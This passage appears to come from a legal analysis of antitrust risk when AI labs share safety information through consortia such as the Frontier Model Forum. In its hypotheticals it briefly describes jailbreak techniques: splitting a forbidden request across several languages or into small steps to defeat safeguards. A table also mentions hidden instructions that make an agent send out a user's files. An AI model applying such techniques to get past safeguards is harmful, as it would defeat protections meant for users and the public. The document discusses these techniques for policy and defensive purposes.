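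The same limits apply to side conversations, which a consortium can hardly police but can explicitly cover in its rules. The *Antitrust Guidelines* of OAGi, a business-software standards group, forbid members to discuss barred subjects at social gatherings "even in jest". The *Antitrust and Competition Law Policy* of BSR, a sustainability network, rules out "off the record" talk.

The Linux Foundation expects participants to insist on accurate minutes and to make sure that everyone who took part receives them. Some groups also record their calls. One LF Networking agenda lists the start of the recording, then the antitrust policy, then the group's AI projects. A recording can prove exactly what someone objected to, but it also preserves careless remarks.

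### The policies of the Linux Foundation, OASIS and MLCommons

The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), where AI companies and their customers work together on agents. AAIF's *Working Groups* lists a group on agents that buy and sell things, with a chair from Shopify and a co-chair from OpenAI. OASIS hosts CoSAI. The table compares the Linux Foundation's policy with a summary of OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines* written for staff.

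| | Linux Foundation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who should stop an improper discussion | Any participant, by protesting | Staff, by redirecting it or shutting it down |
| When a lawyer must attend | No set occasion | No set occasion |
| Who advises members | Their own lawyers | Their own lawyers |
| What happens after a breach | The objector has the protest minuted or tells the foundation's lawyer | Staff document the incident |
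| Penalty | None stated | None stated |

OASIS's approach depends on an alert staff member being in the meeting, while the Linux Foundation's depends on engineers being willing to confront people they work with every week. A consortium could easily use both. The Linux Foundation's policy also mentions product "introduction dates", which would cover the launch of an AI model. The OASIS summary lists pricing, distribution and the division of markets, customers or suppliers, then adds anything else that competitors should not discuss. A staff member would have to work out that a launch date belongs in that last category.

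OASIS (2008) changed the text's title from "Policy" to "Guidelines" when its board approved it in February 2008. Members must still follow the rules, because OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* lists them among the terms of its membership agreements, including the one for open projects such as CoSAI. A sponsor that ignored them could be in breach of contract. Volunteers who attend CoSAI's workstreams without joining may not have signed that agreement. The Linux Foundation avoids this gap by applying its policy to non-members who take part.

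The Linux Foundation also says that its policy is conservative and is not meant "to create duties or obligations beyond what the Antitrust Laws actually require". This helps if a plaintiff argues that breaking the policy amounts to breaking the law. The foundation can still bind members by contract, since a Linux Foundation agreement for joining one of its funded projects requires participants to follow the policies its board adopts.

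MLCommons is harder to compare because its joining instructions do not mention antitrust. It is also unclear when it requires a lawyer to attend or what it does after a breach. Its access rules may help compliance indirectly. Affiliates, a free category below membership, can follow open working groups as "silent participants" and could later testify about what they heard. MLCommons also asks people to use a work email address to access meetings and documents, which makes it easier to establish which companies attended. But affiliates cannot attend closed activities, where members might be more candid.

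Some bodies elsewhere have stronger powers. MEF Forum's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) allow the telecoms group to restrict a member's rights if it reasonably believes, on a lawyer's advice, that it might otherwise break the law. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software, tells members in its *Appendix 9* to report violations to its board. That would work less well at the Frontier Model Forum, where most of the directors reading the report would be employees of the rivals involved.

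Penalizing violations would make an antitrust policy more credible, but expelling a competitor could provoke an exclusion claim like those in *Silver* and *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. Asking the company to send a different engineer would usually be safer.

### Federal advice to trade associations

In 2014, the FTC told trade associations that no special antitrust rules apply to them. It had just settled with an association of music teachers whose code of ethics barred members from soliciting one another's students. A consortium's lawyers therefore have to check its written rules as well as its members' conversations.

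In its general guidance, the FTC considers a hypothetical sales manager who wants to tell an industry consultant about a planned price rise. It advises guarding future plans closely, because the consultant might pass them to competitors and help them reach an agreement. A lab's engineer should be equally careful about telling consortium staff when a model will launch.

Part of that guidance is out of date. It still describes a "safety zone" for exchanging data that is collected by a third party, is more than three months old, and comes from at least five participants, none contributing more than 25% of any statistic. The Justice Department withdrew this and other information-sharing safe harbours in February 2023, according to Mondaq's *Managing DOJ FTC Scrutiny of Trade Association Activity for Anticompetitive Overreach*, so a consortium can no longer count on avoiding a challenge from the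 agencies by meeting those conditions.

The FTC's advice does not tell associations to bring a lawyer to meetings or keep minutes. Private lawyers have added such details. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC to Trade Associations* suggests asking whether meetings follow their agendas, whether attendees are reminded about the law and whether they can talk off the record. An association that is still unsure about a proposed rule can ask FTC staff for an advisory opinion.

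### What attendance proves

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint noted that the companies belonged to the same trade associations, and the dissenting justices quoted Adam Smith's warning that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. The majority replied that Smith's remark did not justify making a business hire lawyers merely because it shared a trade association with a competitor that charged the same price.

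Lower courts have followed that approach. *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) concerned guitar makers that had adopted similar limits on advertised discounts while attending the same trade shows. A federal appeals court held that taking part in such meetings did not suggest an illegal agreement. A group of associations cited the case in a joint letter published by ICI (2026), the investment-fund industry's association. They asked the federal agencies to say that a trade association's involvement "raises no additional antitrust concerns". That claim goes too far for a small group of leading rivals, because a meeting gives them an opportunity to agree even if it does not prove that they did.

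That opportunity can matter when a complaint adds detail. In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2010), customers alleged that mobile carriers had exchanged price information at association meetings and had formed a "leadership council" that promoted cooperation instead of competition. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, partly because of those allegations. Five years later, after the customers had seen the carriers' internal documents, the same court ruled for the carriers because the evidence did not show an agreement. By then, the carriers had incurred legal expenses that an early dismissal would have avoided.

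Minutes rarely help defendants on a motion to dismiss, because the judge generally looks only at the complaint. Later in the case, a company can use them to show that a meeting covered only jailbreaks. But if the minutes are published, a plaintiff can read them before suing and may find in them the specific facts that *Twombly* requires.

Records can also become damaging evidence. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court condemned an information exchange among hardwood producers and quoted a chairman who had told a meeting that business would be good if production did not increase. A court could read a similar remark about the pace of AI releases the same way.

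### Why a lawyer's presence does not keep a meeting secret

The legal guide *Trade Associations* recommends having an antitrust lawyer attend or monitor activities that carry some risk, partly because the lawyer's presence helps dispel suspicion. Having a lawyer present does not make the conversation confidential.

Attorney–client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyer if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. A lawyer's presence does not turn a technical discussion into legal advice, and a company usually loses the privilege if it shares the advice with outsiders, including its rivals in a consortium meeting.

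Parties with a common legal interest, such as companies defending the same lawsuit, can share privileged communications without losing the privilege. Many courts do not apply this exception to companies that share only a commercial interest, and New York's highest court held in *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016) that the parties must be facing litigation or reasonably expect it. Lawyers for the AI companies that subscribers sued in September 2026 could probably plan a joint defence in private. A monthly call about jailbreaks would probably not qualify, even if every company sent a lawyer.

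Members also need to know whom the lawyer represents. The consortium's lawyer normally represents only the consortium, but courts sometimes find that the lawyer owes duties to members too. In *Westinghouse v. Kerr-McGee* (1978), oil companies had given confidential information about their uranium businesses to a law firm working for their trade association. Lawyers in another office of the firm then sued several of the companies for Westinghouse. A federal appeals court held that the firm owed duties to the oil companies because it had led them to believe it would keep their information confidential. A member would be unwise to rely on a court reaching the same result, and should discuss its confidential information with its own lawyer instead.

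Even valid privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer can refuse to reveal what she asked her company's lawyer after a meeting, but she has to answer if a plaintiff's lawyer asks whether anyone at the meeting mentioned a launch date.

### A launch month slips out

Suppose researchers from three invented labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, join a consortium call about jailbreaks while the consortium's lawyer listens. Alder's researcher says that splitting a forbidden request across several languages defeats the safeguards on Alder's public model in 40 of 100 attempts. Birch's researcher has reproduced the attack and says, "We'll fix it in the new model, which comes out in March."

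The lawyer should interrupt before anyone else responds. She should say that the group cannot discuss release dates and ask the others not to confirm, compare or comment on the month. She should not ask why Birch chose March, because the answer would reveal more. The group can then return to the jailbreak, and Birch's researcher can still report what the other labs need to know, for example that extra training cut the attack's success rate to 5 in 100 attempts.

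If Cedar's researcher instead replies that his lab was also planning for March, the lawyer should end the call. The two rivals have now told each other their plans, and one could next propose that they wait for each other.

Assuming nobody replied, the minutes could read:

> 2:20 p.m. A participant referred to the timing of an unreleased product. Counsel stopped the discussion and reminded participants of the antitrust policy. Nobody responded to the remark. The group returned to item 2.

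The minutes leave out the month so that people who missed the call don't learn it from them. Leaving out the whole incident would be worse, because the minutes would look like a cover-up if a witness later described the remark. The lawyer can keep the exact words in a separate note. If the consortium recorded the call, it should restrict access to the recording but keep it, because deleting it to obstruct an investigation can be a crime.

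Each of the three researchers should tell their company's lawyer the same day. Lawyers at Alder and Cedar should tell their researchers not to share the month with anyone who plans launches, and should preserve documents showing what their labs had already planned. If Cedar postpones its own launch a week after the call, a memo written before the call citing a chip shortage as the reason would be better evidence of an independent decision than anything in the minutes. Each lab should also decide for itself when to repair its models, without promising the others a date.

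Birch's remark alone would probably not violate Section 1, because nobody agreed to anything. The consortium's lawyer should still speak to the researcher and, if it happens again, ask Birch to send someone else.

### The cost of having a lawyer on every call

If six labs and their consortium each sent an outside lawyer, at $1,000 an hour, to a weekly one-hour call, the lawyers would cost $364,000 a year, far more than the $202,278 that the Frontier Model Forum spent on all its legal work in its first year. A start-up would pay $52,000 a year for its own lawyer on the call, 20 times the $2,600 that CoSAI charges its smallest corporate sponsors. The technology trade group NetChoice told the federal agencies that unclear rules on collaboration act as "a tax on participation", especially for smaller firms. NetChoice was asking for clearer protection for its industry, but these costs support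 its point about smaller firms.

The delay in getting a lawyer may matter more than the cost. If a lab discovers on a Saturday night that criminals are using a new prompt to make rivals' agents transfer money, its engineers cannot reasonably wait until Monday for a lawyer.

A consortium can reduce both drawbacks by approving classes of topics in advance. The OPC Foundation's *Antitrust Competition Policy* (2026) bars any discussion of prices, customers, market shares or limits on production unless members first consult a lawyer. The geospatial standards body OGC explains in *Antitrust Compliance* that consulting a lawyer lets the lawyer assess a practice before members adopt it. An AI consortium's lawyers could use the same method to approve descriptions of attacks on public models, steps for reproducing them and technical fixes. Engineers could then call one another at any hour, keep a short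 log and let a lawyer check a sample of the logs each week.

Engineers would still have to recognise when a conversation had moved beyond the approved topics. Training helps. The IETF, which develops internet standards, teaches participants which topics to avoid and how to raise concerns, and has separate advice for group leaders. But the hardest questions may come up in an emergency. If someone on the Saturday call asks whether all the labs should switch off money transfers until Monday, prior approval for technical warnings would not cover the answer, so the engineers would need to reach a lawyer that night.

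Small companies would save the most from shared approval, since they would not need a lawyer on each call. They would also depend more on the consortium's lawyer, who does not normally represent them. A start-up could pay its own lawyer to review the approved list at the start and after each change, which might take a few hours a year instead of 52.

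## Information firewalls: the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed in writing on which topics they may share information about. They may warn one another about weaknesses in their models, attacks on those models and dangerous new abilities, and the Forum has built systems to carry these warnings. These rules and systems form an information firewall, which lets rivals share safety information while withholding commercial information.

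### How the agreement came about

When the Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to set up secure ways to share safety information. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with the member companies' technical experts and lawyers to define what members could share and to set up the necessary legal protections. All the members signed, and the Forum announced the agreement on March 28, 2025, 20 months after its launch.

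In the meantime, the Forum had tried briefings based on members' publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was a cautious start, because a company that publishes a finding has already decided to let its rivals read it.

### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

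| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human direction |

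One incident can involve all three. Criminals (a threat) might use a jailbreak (a vulnerability) to get help from a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers (a capability of concern).

None of the categories mentions prices, customers or release dates. However, members may share information that relates to a category, so a report on a dangerous capability could qualify even if it included a launch date. The categories limit the subjects of meetings, but members need other rules to keep commercial details out of the reports.

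### Why the agreement is voluntary, narrow and closed

Because sharing is voluntary, a member can withhold any fact that its lawyers consider commercially sensitive. Nothing the Forum has published requires a company to act on a warning it receives, so each company can decide for itself whether to retrain a model or withdraw a feature. This makes it harder to argue that the members agreed on a joint response.

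It is a weaker answer to the claim that the exchange itself is unlawful. In *Container Corporation*, the Supreme Court held that sharing prices with the expectation of receiving prices in return was enough to establish an agreement. AI labs also share warnings partly in the hope of receiving some, so their defence depends mainly on what information they share.

The agreement's narrow scope helps more, because an exchange about jailbreaks and cyberattacks is easier to justify than a general one about AI development. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Forum published in May 2026, also gives a practical reason for the limits. A focused agreement brings together the teams that work on a problem and gives them information they can use.

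Restricting the exchange to members helps a company protect its trade secrets, because the law requires reasonable efforts to keep them secret. But courts have been more comfortable with exchanges of information that buyers can also see, such as the summaries in *Maple Flooring*. A closed exchange also gives outsiders a reason to complain of exclusion, although publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers.

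### What recipients may do with a warning

The Forum's brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Members may use it to:

- detect threats;
- develop models more safely;
- prepare for incidents;
- evaluate models;
- strengthen safeguards;
- carry out safety research;
- write internal safety policies;
- monitor systems for misuse;
- find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Suppose a lab called Alder sends jailbreak prompts to its rivals, including a lab called Birch. Birch may use the prompts to test its own model and train it to refuse similar requests, but not to advertise that Alder's model is easier to break, because advertising is not on the agreement's list of permitted uses.

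Most of the entries limit use to safety or security, but in practice it can be hard to tell which uses qualify. Training a model to recognise malicious code, for example, may also make it better at programming. The entry for safety research is looser than most. It includes enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations", which could also show a company how its products compare with a rival's.

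Limits on how recipients may use information work poorly for facts they can act on without being detected. Alder would notice if Birch copied Alder's prompts into an advertisement, but nobody could tell whether a Birch manager who had learned Alder's launch month considered it when choosing Birch's own date. Removing such facts before sending a report is therefore safer than forbidding recipients to use them.

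### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop materials on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a doctor and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the nerves. The materials include guidance on how models should answer such questions and data sets for testing them.

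In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not describe the improvements or say how many warnings members had sent, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether the exchange has stopped an attack.

The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on the pilot and exploring ways to share information with governments. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named any participants.

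In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's scale rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared scale could help the firewall, because a lab could tell its rivals that a problem is urgent without explaining how it affects the lab's products. As with other shared tests, the antitrust risk would come from a joint promise to withdraw models that scored badly.

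### What remains private

The Forum has published the agreement's categories, the permitted uses and the names of the companies that signed. It does not appear to have published the contract. Outsiders therefore do not know:

- who checks a report before other members see it;
- what details the sender must remove;
- which employees may read it and how long they may keep it;
- what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

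The Forum says that its "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance, but it has not explained how. It has good reason to keep some technical controls secret, since hackers would want a store of working jailbreaks, but it could publish the contract's antitrust clauses without helping an attacker. In a lawsuit, the members would probably have to produce the contract, and the court would also look at the information they had shared.

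### How an information firewall works

Companies in many industries use similar techniques when they need to share information with competitors, for example while planning a merger or taking part in a salary survey. Each technique has a cost when the information concerns safety:

| Technique | How it works | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Members may send only the kinds of information on a list | A new kind of danger may not fit |
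| Removal of commercial detail | The sender deletes prices, customers, dates and product names | Recipients lose context |
| Aggregation | Someone combines several companies' figures before sharing them | Recipients cannot see which model has the problem |
| Delay | Recipients see the information only after it has lost its commercial value | The warning may arrive too late |
| Neutral intermediary | An outsider checks and forwards each report | Checking takes time, and the outsider becomes a target for hackers |
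| Limited recipients | Only named employees may read a report | Someone who could help may not see it |
| Limits on use | Recipients may use the information only for safety | Senders cannot easily check |

Aggregation does little to hide individual figures in a small group. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each count the serious jailbreaks they found last month, and an intermediary tells them that the average was 12. If Alder found 10, it knows that Birch found 14. If a third lab also reported and the average was still 12, Alder would know only that the other two found 26 between them. The Forum has six members, and not all of them will have figures to report every time.

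An intermediary can read each report before any competitor does and reject it if it mentions a launch date. The Forum's staff could do this, although most of the directors who oversee them come from the member companies. To avoid becoming the hub of a conspiracy, the staff should not tell one lab how the others plan to respond to a warning.

Limiting who receives shared information is harder in AI than in many other industries. A company can keep a rival's information away from its sales team, but its safety staff often help decide when a model is ready for release. An employee who reads about a rival's unreleased model might therefore help decide on her own company's launch days later. Her employer could keep her out of that decision, but it would lose the judgment of someone who knows about the danger.

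### Reporting a dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose Alder's safety team discovers that its next model is dangerously good at biology. A researcher drafts this report for the other members:

> Alder 5 finished training on October 3. It solved 61% of our hardest virology problems, compared with 38% for Alder 4, mainly because we trained it on laboratory protocols. We plan to release it to drug companies in February. Our usual safeguards failed when a tester split a harmful request into small steps. A new filter on the model's answers blocked 95 of 100 such attempts.

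An intermediary could remove the model's name, its training method, the comparison with the previous model, the customers and both dates. The other members would then receive this version:

> A member has found that a general-purpose model can solve most problems in a difficult virology test. The usual safeguards failed when a tester split a harmful request into small steps. A filter on the model's answers blocked 95 of 100 such attempts. The test questions and a description of the filter are attached.

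The second version is much safer, but it still reveals something about Alder's plans. If no model on the market can solve more than 40% of the problems, the recipients will know that a rival has a better model and may release it soon. They may also be able to guess which rival, since there are few candidates. One of them might then launch its own model sooner, or delay it to add similar abilities.

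If the intermediary holds the report until Alder 5 comes out in February, Birch might release a model with the same ability in December without having tested for it. Aggregation would not help either, because only one lab has a result.

Alder could instead share the test and the filter without saying what it had found, and each rival could run the test on its own models. If the intermediary sent out new tests on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, the arrival of a virology test would not reveal that a member had just had an alarming result. But a busy team might treat the test as routine and leave it for a month.

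If the danger seemed urgent, Alder could also tell the government. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels with US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reporting to the government would not by itself reveal Alder's plans to rivals, but the agency would have to take similar care before warning them.

Information about vulnerabilities and threats is usually easier to separate from product plans than information about dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak of a public model concerns a product that rivals can already buy and test, and a report on hackers mostly describes what the hackers did. A report on a dangerous capability describes the product itself, and before launch, a model's capabilities are among a lab's most valuable secrets. The ability that makes a model useful to drug companies may also make it dangerous.

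### What enforcers said about cybersecurity

In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies that had similar antitrust worries about sharing information on cyberattacks. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies would consider why the companies were sharing, what kind of information they shared and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition.

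The agencies thought that most information about cyberattacks would easily pass antitrust review. One example was a threat signature, a pattern of data that identifies specific malicious software. A company that receives one can block the software but learns nothing about the sender's prices or plans. A jailbreak prompt is similar, because a recipient can use it to recognise an attack. The agencies added that antitrust problems could still arise if companies used the exchange as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

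The statement relied on a letter that the Justice Department sent in October 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. The institute wanted energy companies to share best practices and information about security weaknesses, and perhaps later about attacks in progress. It promised that participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend particular suppliers. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. It considered the proposed bans on discussing price, purchasing and "future product innovation" sufficient to protect competition.

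The Forum could cite this letter with some confidence to support sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats. The letter is much less helpful for capabilities of concern, because a new ability in an unreleased model is a future product innovation. AI labs also compete more directly than many power companies did in 2000, when many still served separate territories.

The 2014 statement also offers no safe harbour or protection from liability, as Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The statement took much of its general analysis from the collaboration guidelines that the agencies have since withdrawn, although they do not appear to have withdrawn the statement itself.

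### The antitrust exemption for cyber threats

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act's antitrust exemption, in the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, allows private companies to exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Companies may also help one another investigate or stop an attack, and they do not have to involve the government.

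The Act sets conditions that resemble a firewall. The sender must check for personal information not directly related to the threat and remove it, or use software that does so. Both sides must protect the shared information from unauthorised access. Recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender sets on how the information is used, which supports rules like the Forum's list of permitted uses. The Act does not entitle other companies, such as labs outside the Forum, to receive the same information.

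The exemption does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning. It would therefore not protect Birch's remark about its March launch, even during a conversation about a cyberattack.

Congress wrote the Act with ordinary computer systems in mind, so it fits some AI information much better than other kinds:

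| Information | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses of hackers trying to steal a model | Almost certainly | They are attacking a computer system |
| Hidden instructions that make an AI agent send out a user's files | Very probably | The attack exposes data on a computer system |
| A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write malicious software | Unclear | The software could harm computers, but the jailbreak may not compromise the chatbot's own system |
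| A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a biological weapon | Probably not | The main danger is to people, not to computers or data |
| An unreleased model's score on a virology test | Almost certainly not | It describes a product's abilities |

The Act may not cover every jailbreak, though a lab could argue that each one defeats a security control, whatever the user wants to know. The Act defines security controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their information, and a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus may still be working normally in those respects. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which could rule out some jailbreaks.

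Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but he thought Congress should still update them, for example to include distillation attacks.

### A law that keeps expiring

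The Act was in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11. It has lapsed twice since the Forum's members signed their agreement. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November through January 30, 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It then lapsed again until President Trump signed another renewal on February 3, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) explains.

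The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on it at the time. The current deadline comes from a stopgap funding bill that DiMolfetta (2026) described in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

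Members of both parties support a longer renewal. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to extend the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version of the bill included the extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long renewal to limit government efforts to influence online speech.

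A lapse removes the exemption but does not make sharing illegal. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warns that losing the exemption raises the risk, particularly for sharing among private companies. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in existing exchanges, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. The Forum faces the same difficulty as it tries to bring other developers into its pilot.

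Even after the Act expires, it protects sharing that took place before then. If Congress misses the deadline, a lab that warned its rivals on December 10 about hackers trying to steal its model would keep the exemption, but for a warning sent on December 12 it would have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement.

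## Recommendations that each firm adopts on its own

Rivals that read the same warning about a dangerous model may want to respond in the same way. Consortia usually publish a recommendation and let each company decide for itself whether to follow it, without promising the others that it will. This is called unilateral adoption. If six labs adopt the same test because each finds it useful, they have not made an agreement, so Section 1 does not apply.

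### Publishing, recommending, promising and punishing

Suppose a consortium develops a test of how often an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. It could use the test in four ways:

| What the consortium does | What it might write | What the members have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a method | "This test measures how often an agent obeys hidden instructions." | To write a test together |
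| Recommends the method | "Developers should run this test before releasing an agent." | To give the same advice |
| Collects promises | "Members will not release an agent that fails more than 5% of the time." | To limit what they sell |
| Punishes members that do not comply | "Members that release a failing agent will lose access to shared warnings." | To limit what they sell and to enforce the limit |

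If the consortium only publishes the test, the main antitrust risk is that the test's designers favoured their own products, as in *Allied Tube*.

Recommending the test adds little risk if developers can ignore the advice. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued the Academy over a press release that called a new operation for short-sightedness experimental and urged caution. A federal appeals court ruled for the Academy because it had not restrained anyone. The Academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation, disciplined those who continued, or persuaded hospitals and insurers to refuse the procedure. Another appeals court had taken a similar view in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), where an oil-industry association was slow to certify a new pump part but buyers remained free to use it.

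A promise creates the agreement that a plaintiff must prove, but that agreement is not necessarily illegal. If members promised to run the test and publish their scores, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the members could argue that the scores help customers compare products. A promise to withhold any agent that fails is harder to defend because it limits what customers can buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel was similarly divided. One member thought a standards organisation could address safety within existing law, while another wanted guidance or an exemption for "any explicit coordination".

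Punishing those who don't comply makes an agreement easier to prove and more harmful. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent investigators into shops and fined members that broke its rules. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild and held that the copying, even if wrongful, did not excuse the guild's conduct. AI labs that jointly cut off a company for releasing an unsafe model would have a similar problem.

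Members may also feel bound by a rule that nobody has enforced. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house asked 36 lawyers what they would charge to check the title. Nineteen replied, and all quoted at least the minimum fee in the county bar association's published schedule. The state bar had never disciplined a lawyer for charging less, but its ethics opinions warned that doing so habitually could be misconduct. The Supreme Court held that the schedule was illegal price fixing, but said a purely advisory schedule would have raised a different question.

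### Advice that pays only if everyone follows it

A company's claim that it adopted a recommendation on its own is most believable when the company would benefit from following it even if its rivals did not. For example, if the hidden-instruction test costs a lab $200,000 to run and prevents $2 million in fraud losses, the lab has a good reason to run it whatever its rivals do.

Suppose a consortium of six labs recommends waiting 90 days before every release, and each lab values the extra safety at $50 million. A lab that waited alone would lose $300 million in sales to its rivals, but if every lab waited, each would lose only $20 million. Waiting is worthwhile for a lab only if its rivals wait too, so if all six wait, a plaintiff can argue that each was relying on the others.

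The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. A recommendation addressed to every leading lab could play the same role as the cinema operator's letter in that case. Calling the recommendation voluntary would not explain why each lab accepted a $300 million risk.

A lab might still have its own reasons to wait, such as a fear of lawsuits or a large customer's demand for more testing. It should record those reasons when it makes the decision and avoid telling rivals its plans beforehand. If it also decides before the consortium publishes its advice, a plaintiff will find it hard to argue that the advice caused the delay.

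### The wording of two documents

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes what a company's plan for managing severe risks should contain. It covers identifying risks, evaluating models, reducing risks and assigning responsibility. The Forum mostly says what such plans "should" do and lets each developer set its own thresholds and make its own release decisions. The brief is therefore a recommendation, and it has no adoption schedule or system for reporting compliance.

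However, all six current Forum members had already made a related promise in May 2024, when they and 10 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. A plaintiff could call the second promise an agreement among rivals to limit output.

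The AI companies could not defend the promise solely by saying that they made it to the British and South Korean governments, which had organised the summit. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint programme of buying surplus gasoline, but the Supreme Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity. The AI companies' better argument is that each signatory chooses its own thresholds. They would lose that argument if the Forum recommended a single threshold and its members promised to use it.

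Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains recommendations for companies that build AI media tools, people who create media with those tools, and publishers. One recommendation is to tell audiences when content is synthetic. The Partnership says it does not audit or certify the organisations that support the framework, so the document looks more like advice than a rule.

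Other features make it look more like a promise. Organisations sign up publicly and have to submit case studies, and the document's subtitle is *A Framework for Collective Action*. The antitrust risk is still low for advice about labels. It would be higher if labs signed up to a recommended 90-day wait before launch and published case studies on their last three launches, because each lab could then check whether its rivals had waited.

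A statement that a document is voluntary is useful evidence of what the consortium intended, but a court would also look at what members said and did. If an email circulated with the document read "we are all doing this from June", the disclaimer would be very weak evidence.

### Membership conditions and scorecards

A consortium can turn advice into an obligation by making compliance a condition of membership. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the association had organised an illegal boycott of chiropractors. Its code of ethics had told doctors not to associate professionally with people who practised unscientific medicine, a rule it applied to chiropractors. Members had more reason to follow the code than someone who read the same advice elsewhere.

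The Forum's briefs would become rules in the same way if it began to expel members whose release decisions departed from them.

A public scorecard also puts pressure on companies, but pressure alone is not an agreement. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. The institute does not sell AI models, and the companies do not control its grades. A lab that improves its testing to get a better grade is responding to criticism, as it might to a bad product review.

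If the labs ran the scorecard themselves, the antitrust risk would depend on what they measured and what they did about a low score. A list of members that have published a safety framework would only repeat public facts. A table showing how many days each member took to release a finished model would help the labs police an agreement on release timing. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to stop hosting any low-scoring model on their clouds, the scorecard would become the basis for a boycott.

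### Two alliances that did not survive

The World Federation of Advertisers started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. GARM defined categories such as terrorism and hate speech and described the most extreme content as unsuitable for any advertising. It called its standards voluntary and said that each advertiser decided for itself where to spend its money.

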